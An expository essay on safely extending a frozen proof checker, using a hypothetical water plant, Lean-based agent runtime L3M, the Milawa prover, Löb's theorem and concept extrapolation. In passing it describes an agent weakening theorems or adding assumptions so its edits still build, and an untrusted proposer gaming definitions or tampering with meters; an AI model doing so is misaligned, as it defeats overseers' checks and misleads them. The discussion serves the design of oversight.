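Conservativeness has two weaknesses as an admission test for a frozen checker. One is that no program can decide, for every possible addition, whether it is conservative. Adding a sentence *B* that uses only the original terms is conservative exactly when the axioms already prove *B*. A program that could decide conservativeness could therefore also decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible for a consistent theory that includes the arithmetic of whole numbers. The checker has to rely on something it can inspect, such as the form of the definition, or require a proof that the addition is conservative.

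The lamp shows the other weakness. Suppose the proposer asks to add the new primitive term *u*, for ultraviolet dose, along with the bridge principle that a batch with a dose of 40 or more is disinfected. This addition is conservative. Any situation the old axioms allowed is still possible, because we can assign every batch in it a dose of zero, which makes the bridge principle true whatever the chlorine did. In a separate request, the proposer asks to add its dose meter's reading that batch 7 received 40 units. Without the bridge principle, this also proves nothing about chlorine, time or disinfection. With both additions, the checker can prove that batch 7 is disinfected, although its product is only 2.

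A plant that tested each request separately against the original theory would admit both, and would then rely on the lamp without anyone having decided to trust it. Eliminability prevents this by rejecting *u* at the first request. No sentence about concentration, time and disinfection is equivalent to "batch 7 received a dose of 40", since two batches can match on all three and differ in dose.

People often introduce a word by pointing at something and naming it, and a word introduced this way cannot pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of naming an insect on a branch, which can add to the language a way to refer to something it could not pick out before. "Ultraviolet dose is whatever this meter reads" is a definition of this type. It may be a good way to teach an engineer the word, but a checker that accepts only removable words has to reject it.

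So the advantage of this policy over refusal is convenience, because definitions can make proofs shorter. The plant's proposer also has only chlorine, time, "disinfected" and arithmetic to build definitions from, much less than the suppliers had in Appel's proof-carrying code.

### Definitions and axioms in proof assistants

Proof assistants, the programs in which people write machine-checked mathematics, routinely apply this distinction. An untrusted author can add thousands of definitions to a Lean or HOL project. The system checks their form, and no reviewer has to ask whether they are sound. The checks have to be strict because a definition with the wrong form can introduce a contradiction. If Lean accepted a function on whole numbers with *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1, anyone could subtract *f*(*n*) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. Lean rejects this definition because the function calls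 itself on the same input and never gets closer to an answer.

No check of an axiom's form can show that it is safe. *Taxonomy of Approaches to Trusted Extension of Interactive Theorem Provers*, an outline from a workshop on the subject, therefore lists definitions and non-conservative extensions as separate ways to extend a theory. Lean allows users to add axioms, but it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can see which unfamiliar ones to examine. The list also shows whether the theorem still relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

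A project can be stricter and forbid new axioms. *L3M* forbids them in its own code, except in the modules that evaluate Lean code from elsewhere. Its build checks the code after Lean has translated it into Lean's core language, so an author cannot hide something forbidden behind another name. Each main claim also carries a label that shows whether it rests on Lean's kernel alone, on compiled code or on a named assumption about the world. A program determines the label from the proof, so the proof's author cannot choose it.

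The plant could copy both practices. Its proposer could define "exposure", "well-exposed" and anything else of the right form. But "40 units of ultraviolet disinfect water" would be an axiom, and the checker would refuse to add it, whatever the proposer called it.

### Tools that an agent builds for itself

L3M, a runtime for AI agents, extends the idea from words to actions. An agent that keeps repeating a sequence of steps can write them once as a Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. In the paper's example, an agent writes a program that collects the "to do" comments in a directory of code, so the language model processes the result once instead of reading the files one at a time.

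The agent's permissions take the form of tokens. A token is a value that carries its own scope, such as the directories that the agent may write to or the websites that it may visit, and only one module of the runtime can create each type of token. When the agent submits a program, the runtime makes three checks:

1. **The seal.** The program must be a single expression, written in a restricted vocabulary that has no way to create a token and no direct route to the operating system. It may not use unsafe code, or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. The runtime inspects the program's shape before Lean translates it, because translation can itself run code, and a later rejection could not undo what that code had done.
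2. **The type.** The program must declare which types of access it uses, out of eleven that the runtime offers to programs. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, Lean reports an error and the program goes no further.
3. **The surface.** The declared access must be of a type allowed to programs, and the runtime offers the tool to the agent only if the agent's own tokens cover it.

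At run time, the program receives the tokens the agent already holds and cannot create new ones. It can start helper agents, but only through the same gate the agent would have to use. So the program can reach only what the agent that wrote it could already reach, much as a defined word can express only what the original vocabulary could. The paper summarizes this as "Capability grows; authority does not." The runtime sends some risky calls to a reviewer and occasionally to a person, but the limit on what a program can reach doesn't depend on these reviews.

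The evidence for this limit is of several types, and *L3M* is careful to keep them apart.

| Claim about an admitted program | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Its syntax contains no forbidden construction | A theorem |
| Every constant that it names directly is an admitted one | A theorem |
| Lean's translation and the code that performs each access behave as intended | Trust |
| A malicious program cannot get past all the checks taken together | An argument from the design, plus tests |

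The last claim matters most to a worried user, and it has no proof. The word "directly" in the second row also limits the theorem. If the program names an admitted constant that relies on others, the theorem does not cover those others. For "exposure", the substitution argument covers the entire proof. L3M has theorems about some of its checks, but none covers the whole path from the agent's file to a running tool.

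Such claims are worth proving even when they seem obvious. The paper gives a counterexample to a related one, that no helper agent, however far down the chain, can hold more permissions than the top agent has on record. The claim fails one level down, because a helper gains access to its parent's own branches of the code, which the parent's stored permissions do not list. The paper proves a weaker bound that allows for these extra branches.

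An agent can still do harm even if its reach is perfectly limited. If it may read a secret key and publish files, it can write a program that publishes the key in a file, and every step will be within its permissions. Similarly, when the proposer dosed a batch with 40 milligrams of chlorine, every term was within the plant's vocabulary.

The measured benefit of these tools is small so far. In a test on 37 computing tasks with three attempts at each, agents without access to a command shell solved ten tasks (27.0%) when they could load their own programs and nine (24.3%) when they could not. The developers had not tuned the system or prompted the agents to write programs, so the test provides little evidence of how useful such tools could become.

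### Whether a definition means what its name suggests

Suppose the proposer submits this definition:

drinkable(*x*) ↔ disinfected(*x*).

It meets both conditions and has the right form. The proposer can use it to prove that the over-chlorinated batch, at 40 milligrams per litre, is drinkable.

The definition has not made the checker more permissive, since it would have released this batch anyway. The danger is in how people use the word. An official who sees "drinkable: proved" in the plant's log may decide that a separate test for excess chlorine is a waste of money. If the town later writes a contract requiring every batch to be drinkable, the proposer can satisfy it without changing anything.

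A definition can mislead even when it is proposed in good faith. Division by zero has no natural value, so formal systems often define the answer as zero so that the division symbol can always be eliminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes some odd sentences true, such as the claim that two different numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number (zero). At the plant, a proposer might define the average concentration of a week's batches as the sum of their concentrations divided by the number of batches. In a week when the plant was shut, the average would be 0, and the log would record a proof that the week's water was well below the chlorine limit.

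Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, point out that a proof assistant can give very high confidence in a proof, but proving the wrong theorem is of limited use. Only someone who can read both the formal statement and the ordinary-language one can notice the mistake, and even for them, comparing the two is a difficult skill. The people who translate a requirement into logic usually leave no record that others could check, apart from their comments.

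Gordon and Matskevich propose letting people state requirements in a restricted form of English, which Lean translates by fixed rules. A dictionary gives each word a grammatical role and a formal meaning. For "four is even", it lists "four" as a noun phrase meaning the number 4, "even" as an adjective meaning the property of being even, and "is" as a word that applies the property to the subject. The rules of grammar combine these into the formal statement even(4), and Lean keeps a certificate showing how it interpreted each word. They tried a prototype on English descriptions of specifications from a popular textbook, and it translated all of them correctly with a modest dictionary and a few minor wording changes.

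They preferred fixed rules to machine learning partly because a learned translator can't guarantee a sensible result, and partly because few leave a record that explains why a word came out as it did. Language models that translate better would weaken the first objection but not the second. Training examples are also scarce for the new terms that new work tends to use, including a proposer's words, which are new by design.

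A certificate would let the town's official look up "drinkable" and find that it means "disinfected". But if the proposer writes that definition, the certificate accurately records a bad choice, and the official has to notice what the definition leaves out.

Eliminability makes that reading easier than it would be for an axiom. An auditor can unfold every defined word in a theorem until only original terms remain, then check whether the result is what the town wanted. "Every batch is drinkable" unfolds to just "every batch is disinfected." If a long chain of definitions unfolds into something too large to read, the auditor can test the definition on known cases instead. One batch with 40 milligrams of chlorine would be enough to show that this definition of "drinkable" is wrong.

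The problem becomes harder if the proposer can also change the statement it has to prove. L3M's developers raise this problem for agents that try to improve L3M itself. An edit that breaks a proved theorem stops the code from building, but an agent can instead weaken the theorem or add an assumption, and the build will succeed. The developers say someone other than the agent should hold the specification and success criteria, and should judge every change against them, including the assumptions its proofs use. A frozen checker already provides part of this protection, because its acceptance rule requires "disinfected" and the proposer cannot redefine an original term. The town's contract has no such protection if it uses the proposer's word "drinkable".

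## The case for letting the checker approve a proved replacement

Definitions do not help with the plant's year-long schedule, which uses only the original terms but needs a longer proof than the checker will read. A new word may shorten the plan's statement, but the checker still has to do every multiplication. Under a policy of proved replacement, the plant installs the proposer's faster checking program if the old checker accepts a proof about it. Nobody has to read the new program or trust its author.

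### When a program can stand in for a proof

Davis and Schwartz (1977) took up the general question in *Correct-Program Technology/Extensibility of Verifiers* and published a journal paper on it in 1979. Davis (2003) described the problem in *retaining "certainty"*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, as how to retain certainty while adding more powerful methods to an existing proof checker. Another subscriber later put the question more exactly. Suppose a formal system proves that every formula a certain program outputs is provable in that system. Running the program may be much faster than checking the proofs. When is it safe to count its outputs as theorems? Davis (2008) replied in *mechanical theorem metachecking* that he and Schwartz had proved a suitable metatheorem in the 1979 paper, meaning a theorem about the proof system rather than one inside it.

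A theorem of this kind needs two conditions. Let *T* be the checker's theory and *P* the program.

1. *T* proves that, for every statement *A*, if *P* outputs *A* then *A* has a proof in *T*.
2. Whenever *T* proves that some statement has a proof in *T*, the statement really does have one.

If both hold, everything *P* outputs is a theorem of *T*. When *P* outputs *A*, the run is a finite calculation that *T* can retrace, so *T* proves that *P* outputs *A*. By the first condition, *T* then proves that *A* has a proof, and by the second, *A* does have one.

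The old checker can test the first condition, because the proposer has to submit a proof of it. The second is a fact about *T* itself, which the designers have to satisfy themselves of before they allow any replacements. A rule that goes from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself is called a reflection rule. Artemov (1998) argues in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* that any verification system that is fully sound, extensible and stable must have one.

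At the plant, *P* is the fast program, which outputs "every batch in this schedule is disinfected" when every product is at least 6. To meet the first condition, the proposer describes a procedure that turns any such schedule into an ordinary proof, using ten steps per batch, and shows by induction on the number of batches that the result is always valid. The argument is the same length whether the schedule covers a day or a century, and nobody has to run the procedure.

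### Milawa's first checker and its switch

In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Jared Davis (2009), not the Martin Davis of the metatheorem, built Milawa, a working system based on this principle. He modeled it on ACL2, a powerful theorem prover whose built-in methods look nothing like simple rules of logic. People had extended ACL2 by adding code that had to be trusted, and Davis lists 17 releases between 1998 and 2009 that fixed reasoning errors. He wanted comparable power with less code to trust.

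Milawa starts as a small program, the kernel. About 800 lines of it are a proof checker that accepts only the primitive rules of the logic. A proof is a tree of steps, and each step gives a rule, a conclusion, the subproofs it relies on and any extra information the rule needs. The checker tests every step. The rest of the kernel handles four commands. Two define new functions, one submits a theorem with its proof, and the fourth, "switch", replaces the checker.

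Milawa's logic is also close to a programming language. When a user defines an ordinary function in the logic, the kernel gives the same definition to the Lisp system underneath, which can run it. The first checker is itself such a function, so users can prove theorems about it. A replacement then goes as follows:

1. The user defines a new checker as a function in the logic.
2. The user states its **fidelity claim**: for every object *x* that the new checker accepts as a proof, there is an object *p* that the first checker accepts and that has the same conclusion.
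3. The user submits a proof of this claim, and the checker currently in use checks it.
4. The user gives the switch command. If the kernel finds the fidelity claim among its proved theorems, it uses the new checker from then on.

One of the first additions was a rule for inferring "*B* or *A*" from "*A* or *B*". The first checker lacks this rule but can reach the same conclusion in two steps. It accepts "not *A*, or *A*" outright, and a primitive rule called Cut combines that with "*A* or *B*" to give "*B* or *A*". Davis wrote a function that builds this longer proof for any *A* and *B*, and proved in the logic that its output is always valid and has the right conclusion. So whenever the new checker accepts the shortcut, a full proof exists. Most such shortcuts save only a few steps, though one replaces 126.

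The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. The proof is useful only if the two agree, so the kernel also prevents users from redefining its own functions. Some functions in the logic have no matching program. One of them picks out a proof of a given statement if one exists, and Davis needed it because the logic has no direct way to write "there is". The kernel gives Lisp a stand-in for it that stops with an error.

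A fidelity proof also doesn't guarantee that the new checker will accept any proofs. Davis and Myreen (2015) point out in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe, though useless. At the water plant, however, a hostile proposer could use such a checker to stop every release. The plant might then be unable to replace it, because it would also reject the next fidelity proof. A plant that cannot tolerate this risk should also demand proof that the new program accepts everything the old one did. Davis designed all his checkers to meet this condition, but Milawa's kernel does not require it.

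### Eleven levels

Milawa replaces its checker ten times, going from Level 1 to Level 11, which can accept a whole series of high-level proof methods as one step. Davis could not jump straight to Level 11 because its fidelity proof would have been far too large to write in primitive steps, so he added a few methods at a time. Each new checker's fidelity claim compares it with Level 1, but the checker one level below verifies the proof, which is shorter at that level than in primitive steps.

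Even the first replacement was in doubt. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, and the proofs leading up to it include 4,188 theorems and take 1.7 gigabytes. At Level 6, one attempt at a proof grew to 78 billion "conses", the pairs Lisp builds data from. Davis then hid a recurring case split behind a new definition, which shrank the proof to 759 million conses.

Davis measured the benefit by having Milawa construct the same proofs for different levels. The table gives some of his results for two theorems, one about a rule for "if and only if" and the other about a procedure that evaluates expressions. Sizes are in millions of conses and checking times in seconds.

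| Checker | First theorem: size | First theorem: time | Second theorem: size | Second theorem: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 | Ran out of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 441 | 2,968 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| Level 7 | 36 | 332 | 222 | 1,874 |
| Level 8 | 76 | 50 | 171 | 1,430 |
| Level 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 27 | 163 |

The proof of the first theorem is about 4,600 times smaller at Level 11 than at Level 1, and the checker verifies it about 900 times faster. The gains are uneven across levels. From Level 7 to Level 8, the proof doubled in size, but the checker verified it more than six times faster.

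These figures compare Milawa only with itself, and Level 1 is a harsh baseline because it needs every proof in full, whereas provers in the LCF tradition can discard each step after using it. Davis and Myreen also expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter than Level 1 proofs. So Milawa only partly answers Harrison, who doubted that anyone had shown reflection to be useful in practice. Amine Chaieb and Tobias Nipkow provide a more direct comparison. They verified a procedure for a class of arithmetic formulas in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and Davis says it reportedly ran 200 times faster than an equivalent that produced full proofs. Such gains take work, and Milawa's main programming and proving took Davis about two and a half years.

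Published figures for Milawa differ, mostly through rounding or because they count different things:

- **Bootstrapping proofs.** The dissertation counts 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems in 8.4 gigabytes of files. Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, round this to 13,000 theorems and 8 gigabytes. A later version merges the files into one of 4 gigabytes, because it can share more of the repeated parts. The proofs contain 131 billion conses if each repetition counts, but only about half a billion distinct ones.
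- **Kernel.** The 2015 paper gives 1,700 lines, plus 300 that are needed only on an ordinary Lisp system. Other accounts give 2,000, which may be the sum or just a round number.
- **Checking time.** In 2009, the runs that finished took between 19 hours and 13 days, depending on the computer and the Lisp system. Some Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. The 2011 figure is 16 hours. Davis and Myreen later report five days on a Lisp system they had verified, which was about eight times slower than a leading ordinary one.
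- **The failed Level 1 proof.** The dissertation records that it passed 25 billion conses, while the 2015 paper has 25 gigabytes. The first is probably right, since the dissertation measures all its proofs in conses.

### What Löb's theorem forbids

Milawa's users prove only that a full proof exists, because Löb's theorem rules out the more natural requirement, a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

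The formula □*S* means that *S* has a proof in *T*, a theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* proves *S*. So if *T* is consistent, it cannot prove □*S* → *S* for every *S*, because it would then prove every *S*, including "0 = 1".

The proof uses a standard construction to get a self-referential sentence *C* for which *T* proves *C* ↔ (□*C* → *S*). Now suppose that *T* proves □*S* → *S*.

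1. If *C* has a proof, then so does □*C* → *S*, which is equivalent to it. *T* can also verify the proof of *C*, so □*C* has a proof too. Putting these together gives a proof of *S*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so *T* proves □*C* → □*S*.
2. Combining this with □*S* → *S*, *T* proves □*C* → *S*.
3. But □*C* → *S* is equivalent to *C*, so *T* proves *C*.
4. *T* can verify that proof, so it proves □*C*. By line 2, it proves *S*.

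Suppose Milawa's kernel had required a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. Davis's new checkers accept every proof the first one accepts, so this proof would imply □*S* → *S* for every *S*. Only an inconsistent theory can prove that, so the kernel could not have replaced its first checker even with an exact copy.

The fidelity claim requires less. It has the form "if the new checker accepts a proof of *S*, then □*S*". Both parts are about which proofs exist, and neither asserts *S*. In the last step, a rule in the kernel's code treats *S* as a theorem once *S* has a first-level proof. Löb's theorem limits what *T* can prove, but *T* does not have to prove this rule.

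People still have to trust the rule, and it is safe only under the second condition given earlier, that *T* is right whenever it proves that a proof exists. Consistency isn't enough. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute that axiom. But the enlarged theory proves that every statement has a proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. It therefore proves the fidelity claim of every program, including one that accepts "0 = 1".

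A slightly stronger property, called Σ₁-soundness, is sufficient here. A theory is Σ₁-sound if, whenever it proves that there is a finite object with some property a program can check, such an object exists. If a theory of the kind Milawa uses could prove its own Σ₁-soundness, it could also prove its own consistency. No consistent theory of that kind can do this, so the assurance has to come from outside the theory.

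### A soundness proof from outside

In 2009 that assurance was an ordinary mathematical argument that people could read. Myreen and Davis later replaced it with a machine-checked proof in the HOL4 proof assistant, which they describe in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, a shorter forerunner of the 2015 paper. They note that HOL4 can establish Milawa's soundness because Milawa's logic is considerably weaker than HOL4's higher-order logic.

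The proof shows that Milawa's logic proves only true statements, that the kernel's source code follows that logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs the code correctly. Jitawa had 7,500 lines of verified machine code in 2011 and 8,200 in 2015. Together, the three results imply that if the system halts on an input, Milawa either stops with an error or prints only true theorems.

"Any input" is important if the proposer is untrusted, because it covers every replacement checker that anyone could submit. Myreen and Davis show that the checker in use is always faithful to the logic, and that the kernel's test of the fidelity claim is enough to keep it faithful after a switch. They found two minor errors, an omission in a table of functions and a failure to reject some badly formed definitions, but none that could make Milawa prove something false.

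Users still have to trust HOL4, its model of the processor, a small amount of unverified code that starts the runtime, and the hardware. The plant's designers would also have to trust the chlorine axiom, which no proof assistant can verify. The replacement rule requires only that this axiom not lead *T* to false conclusions about which proofs exist, and a mistaken claim about chlorine would not normally do that. If the axiom is wrong, the new checker approves foul water that the old one would also have approved, given enough time.

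### The faster program gets in and the lamp does not

The proposer could try to get ultraviolet treatment accepted through a replacement checker. In Milawa, a proof step can carry extra information of any kind, and a new checker may use it in any way. So the proposer could write a checker that reads an ultraviolet dose from this information and concludes "disinfected" whenever the dose is 40 or more. The proposer can define this program, but its fidelity claim implies that every batch it approves has a proof from the chlorine axiom, and no such proof exists for a batch with a product of 2. A theory that meets the second condition cannot prove the claim, so the switch fails.

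The same thing happens to good axioms in pure mathematics. Suppose a new checker takes "*T* is consistent" as an axiom. The statement is true if *T* is sound, and it would allow new proofs, but *T* cannot prove it, so the fidelity claim is false. Like a definition, a proved replacement is conservative, meaning that it adds no theorems in the original vocabulary.

The lamp would stay out even if the designers tried to get round Löb's theorem by adding □*S* → *S* as an axiom for every *S*. The new theory could prove more arithmetic, including the consistency of *T*. But two situations can agree on all of arithmetic and satisfy the chlorine axiom, yet differ on whether the lamp-treated batch is disinfected. If *S* has a proof in *T*, then *S* is true in both situations. If it has none, □*S* is false in both, so □*S* → *S* is true in both. Every added axiom therefore holds in both situations,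 and the new theory can prove neither that the batch is disinfected nor that it isn't. The plant needs a fact about ultraviolet light, and trusting its own proofs would not supply one.

The faster program has no such trouble, but admitting it changes what the plant does. The fidelity claim covers only whether a proof exists, so it leaves out the limit of a million steps. If the designers set that limit just to stop the computer running for days, they lose nothing. But if they also relied on it to prevent anyone from getting a year of releases approved at once, the replacement removes a safeguard that isn't in the axioms. To keep that safeguard, the designers would have to write a maximum plan length into the acceptance rule.

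### What agents give up to trust each other's proofs

Löb's theorem causes more difficulty for an agent that delegates decisions, such as Weaver's machine, which could not act on its assistant's report. Before delegating, the agent tries to establish that any action the assistant proves safe is safe. If both reason in *T*, the agent must prove □*S* → *S* for every *S* of the form "this action is safe", but *T* can prove that implication only when it already proves *S*.

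One way out is for an agent to approve only assistants that reason in a weaker system than its own. An agent that reasons in *T* plus the axiom "whatever *T* proves is true" can approve an assistant that reasons in *T*. But that assistant cannot approve another as strong as itself, so each new assistant must be weaker than the last. Fallenstein and Soares found that with naive approaches, the agent in their model either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites of itself, or reasons incorrectly and can put off an important task forever.

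Weaver instead adds to arithmetic a predicate for "assertible" and lets an agent act once it has shown that the relevant statement is assertible. Any such system that is sound about arithmetic can establish that whatever it proves is assertible, and in this sense it verifies its own soundness. The agent can therefore act on its assistant's proofs, and Weaver can handle cases that a licence based on provability alone cannot. The drawback is that the agent cannot in general infer *A* from "*A* is assertible". At the plant, it could establish that "this batch is disinfected" is assertible and release the water, without being able to conclude that the batch is disinfected. The designers would have to draw that conclusion themselves, based on their own confidence in the system. They would also still have to add any claim about the lamp, such as "ultraviolet light disinfects water", as an axiom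 before it could be assertible.

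## The case for human approval of new primitive terms

Under a policy of human approval, people may give the water plant's checker the premise about ultraviolet light that definitions and proved replacements cannot supply. They accept "ultraviolet dose" as a new primitive term, along with a bridge principle connecting it to "disinfected", and the checker may then use both in proofs.

Defenders of this policy can point out that the plant already relies on the same kind of judgment. The designers adopted the axiom that a product of 6 disinfects water because they judged some test results good enough, without a proof. If that was acceptable, engineers who have since run the plant for years can presumably make a similar decision about the lamp. The comparison is imperfect because the designers chose the chlorine axiom before any proposer existed to influence them.

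### What the lamp lets the checker prove

Suppose tank 1 holds a batch with no chlorine, and its dose meter reads 45. After the approval, the checker can use three premises:

1. If *c*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) ≥ 6, then *x* is disinfected (the original axiom).
2. If *u*(*x*) ≥ 40, then *x* is disinfected (the bridge principle).
3. *u*(tank 1) = 45 (the meter reading).

Since 45 is at least 40, the second premise implies that tank 1 is disinfected, and the plant releases the water. The proof doesn't use the chlorine axiom. The conclusion contains only original terms, and the original axioms could not prove it, so the additions have increased the checker's authority.

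This increase is easy to miss during approval, because the bridge principle is conservative until a dose reading is added. The approvers decide on the principle once, but readings then arrive all day without anyone's approval, and each reading of 40 or more releases a tank. So the approvers need to consider the principle together with the readings they expect. The checker can show them a sample tank that it would have held before and would now release. *L3M* similarly shows a person the effect of a risky command, instead of code, when it consults them about it.

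The additions would cause far more trouble if the designers had written the original rule as "a batch is disinfected *if and only if* *c* × *t* is at least 6". Premises 2 and 3 would still prove that tank 1 is disinfected, so the rule would imply that *c* × *t* for tank 1 is at least 6. But the chlorine meter reads 0, so *c* × *t* is 0. The checker could use that contradiction to prove that any batch is disinfected.

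A consistency check on the day of approval could miss this problem. The "if and only if" rule is consistent with the bridge principle as long as every tank with a dose of 40 also gets enough chlorine. The contradiction appears only when a tank gets the lamp without the chlorine. The lamp is meant for that case, so the plant has to test the principle against it in advance. To admit the lamp, the plant would have to weaken the original rule to a plain "if". That is a bigger change than adding a term, because the old rule also allowed proofs that some batches were *not* disinfected, and an alarm may depend on those proofs.

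With the plain "if", consistency is easy to prove. We can take any situation the old axioms allow in which tank 1 has no chlorine, set the tank's dose to 45, and count every batch as disinfected. Both rules only conclude that a batch is disinfected, so both are true in this situation. The new specification is therefore consistent if the old one was. This doesn't show that the rules are correct, because the same proof would work for a rule that moonlight disinfects water.

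### Deciding what the old word meant

Only testing can show whether the lamp kills germs any better than moonlight does. Suppose the engineers find no live germs in 2,995 lamp-treated batches. If one batch in a thousand failed, a trial of that size would include at least one failure about 95% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is lower. But this applies only to water like the water they tested.

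More tests like this would not settle what "disinfected" was supposed to mean. Chlorine stays in the water and kills germs that get in through the pipes. While the plant used only chlorine, germ-free batches at the tank were also protected on the way to the tap, so nobody had to say which of these "disinfected" meant. Ultraviolet light leaves nothing in the water, so water treated with it is germ-free at the tank but has no protection afterwards. Somebody has to decide whether the town wanted that protection too.

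The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, interviewed by Filan (2022) in *18*, an episode of a podcast on AI alignment, calls this situation "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as the model of the world changes. "Concept extrapolation" is the task of extending the old concept to the new model. Armstrong and Gorman explain that most descriptive labels refer to a collection of features that usually occur together, so a label becomes unclear when the features separate.

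An old concept can have one clear successor or several. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but Armstrong gives temperature as an example of a concept with several successors. "It feels hot today" led both to the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how people feel heat. "Disinfected" has at least two plausible successors at the plant, and the proposer has a reason to favour the one that is easier to satisfy.

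Armstrong and his colleagues built a test for AI systems around this problem. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it is given pictures of smiling people labelled "sad". The training pictures do not show whether the face or the word matters, so the system has to produce several possible goals.

Even the number of candidates depends on human judgment. Armstrong describes pictures that contain two copies of a digit, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could classify the pictures by any of hundreds of curves. More unlabeled pictures can show which features actually lead to different classifications, but not which ones people care about. At the plant, the proposer could list possible meanings of "disinfected", and the records could show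 where those meanings give different results, but the town would still have to choose one.

A cautious town could refuse to choose one meaning and release only water that is disinfected in every plausible sense, using the lamp to kill the germs and adding a little chlorine for the pipes. Armstrong similarly suggests combining the candidates for an AI's goals so that none does very badly, for example by adding their logarithms. He calls this a placeholder more than a finished method. Filan pointed out to him that it does not work when the candidate goals are opposed.

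Armstrong lists human feedback as one option alongside others, such as choosing the simplest extension or starting from people's views about how their values should change, and says that nobody yet knows which will work. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an AI might use feedback while people can give it usefully, then continue by itself. A frozen checker cannot continue by itself, because once people can no longer judge a term, nobody can approve it and the checker goes back to refusing.

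*Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* argues that an AI system that is confused by events or torn about what to do should do only what seems clearly good in every respect or, better still, stop and ask. The essay compares this to what an employer would want from a personal assistant in the same position.

An assistant who asks about everything is no use, though. Filan raised the problem that the world is always acquiring new features, if only because the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a new length every day. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but said that very few of these changes matter to anyone's values. A frozen checker has a simpler trigger than an agent that must notice its own confusion, because people need to be consulted only when a proof depends on a term the checker lacks. But this trigger would not flag the plan to use the river water containing lead,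 because that plan had a valid proof in the old terms.

People also have to understand the new term. De Blanc observes that a programmer who assigns values to states by hand must understand the model, and may not understand one that an agent has learned from experience. This is part of the appeal of his automatic translation between models. Ultraviolet dose is easy for a water engineer to understand, but the proposer's later concepts may not be.

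### What the approvers have to examine

The lamp can fail in several ways that the three premises do not cover, so an approval procedure has to examine more than the bridge principle. A proof can settle some of these questions, but not the empirical ones.

| What to examine | Question for the lamp | What a proof can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Does the meter track the light that reaches the germs? | Nothing |
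| Bridge principle | Does a dose of 40 kill the germs, and is that what "disinfected" meant? | Nothing |
| Range of validity | For which water and which germs do the tests hold? | Whether the recorded values for a batch fall within the stated range, but not whether the range is right |
| Consistency | Does the principle contradict the rest of the specification, given the readings the plant expects? | Whether the new specification is consistent if the old one was, when someone can find a proof |
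| Approver | Who may say yes? | Whether the right person's signature is on the approval, but not whether that person judged well |
| Record | Which releases relied on the lamp? | All of it, if the checker keeps its proofs |
| Withdrawal | How does the plant stop using the principle? | Which proofs fail without it, but not what to do about water already released |

Measurement comes first because even a good bridge principle is useless without reliable measurements. The proposer has a reason to tamper with the dose meter, as it would with a germ counter. Armstrong and Gorman describe this weakness in an AI rewarded for cleaner air, as measured by detectors around the world. Even if nobody tampers with the meter, it may be badly placed, for instance right next to the lamp, where the light is strongest.

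The range of validity tends to bring in further terms. Mud blocks ultraviolet light, so a dose that works in clear water may fail after a storm. If *m*(*x*) measures how cloudy the water is, the engineers might narrow the bridge principle to

if *u*(*x*) ≥ 40 and *m*(*x*) ≤ 1, then *x* is disinfected.

Cloudiness is also missing from the original vocabulary, so it needs its own meter and its own approval. It does not need a bridge principle, because here it only restricts what the checker may conclude. Leaving it out would save the approvers some work, but it would also let the plant release muddy water.

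*L3M* follows separation of duties in choosing an approver, the rule that nobody who can write an action may also authorise it. In the plant, the proposer may draft the bridge principle and collect evidence for it, but may not sign the approval or choose who does. A stricter plant would also have someone other than the proposer run the tests.

Withdrawal works only on things the plant still controls. L3M saves the old contents of a file before an agent changes it, so a user can restore them, but this does not help with a message already sent. The plant can stop a tank that is waiting for release, but it cannot take back water that people have drunk. This is a reason to start a new approval with small batches and hold them for a day while the laboratory tests for germs.

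### How Rust lets people vouch for code

Programmers have used a version of this policy for years in Rust, a language for software that needs close control over memory. Rust's compiler checks every program before it runs. One of its main rules is that if several parts of a program share access to an object, none of them may change it directly. This prevents many common errors, such as one part discarding data that another is still reading. The compiler can apply the rule automatically, but it also rejects some safe programs.

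A lock, for example, lets several threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, take turns changing shared data. Rust's basic rule forbids such changes. As Jung, Jourdan and colleagues explain in *RustBelt* (2018), no language can account for every safe low-level technique and still check programs automatically. Rust's designers kept the simple rule and added an exception. Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer may use operations that the compiler does not fully check, and is responsible for using them correctly.

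Rust's standard libraries contain many such unsafe blocks. Their developers claim to have "encapsulated" the unsafe code, meaning that other programmers can use each library's public functions in any way the compiler allows without causing a memory error. One of the simplest examples is Cell, a container whose contents a program can change while several references to it exist. Two restrictions make this safe. A program can copy a value out of the container but cannot get a pointer to the inside, so a change never leaves a pointer to data that no longer exists. The compiler also prevents two threads from sharing a Cell, so they cannot read and write it at the same time.

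The exceptions also caused bugs. The most instructive one, nicknamed "Leakpocalypse", came from an interaction between several libraries that each seemed safe alone. Testing libraries individually does not catch this type of error. Jung and colleagues mention an earlier tool that rediscovered some known bugs in Rust's standard library but could not find bugs caused by interactions between libraries, because it examined one library at a time.

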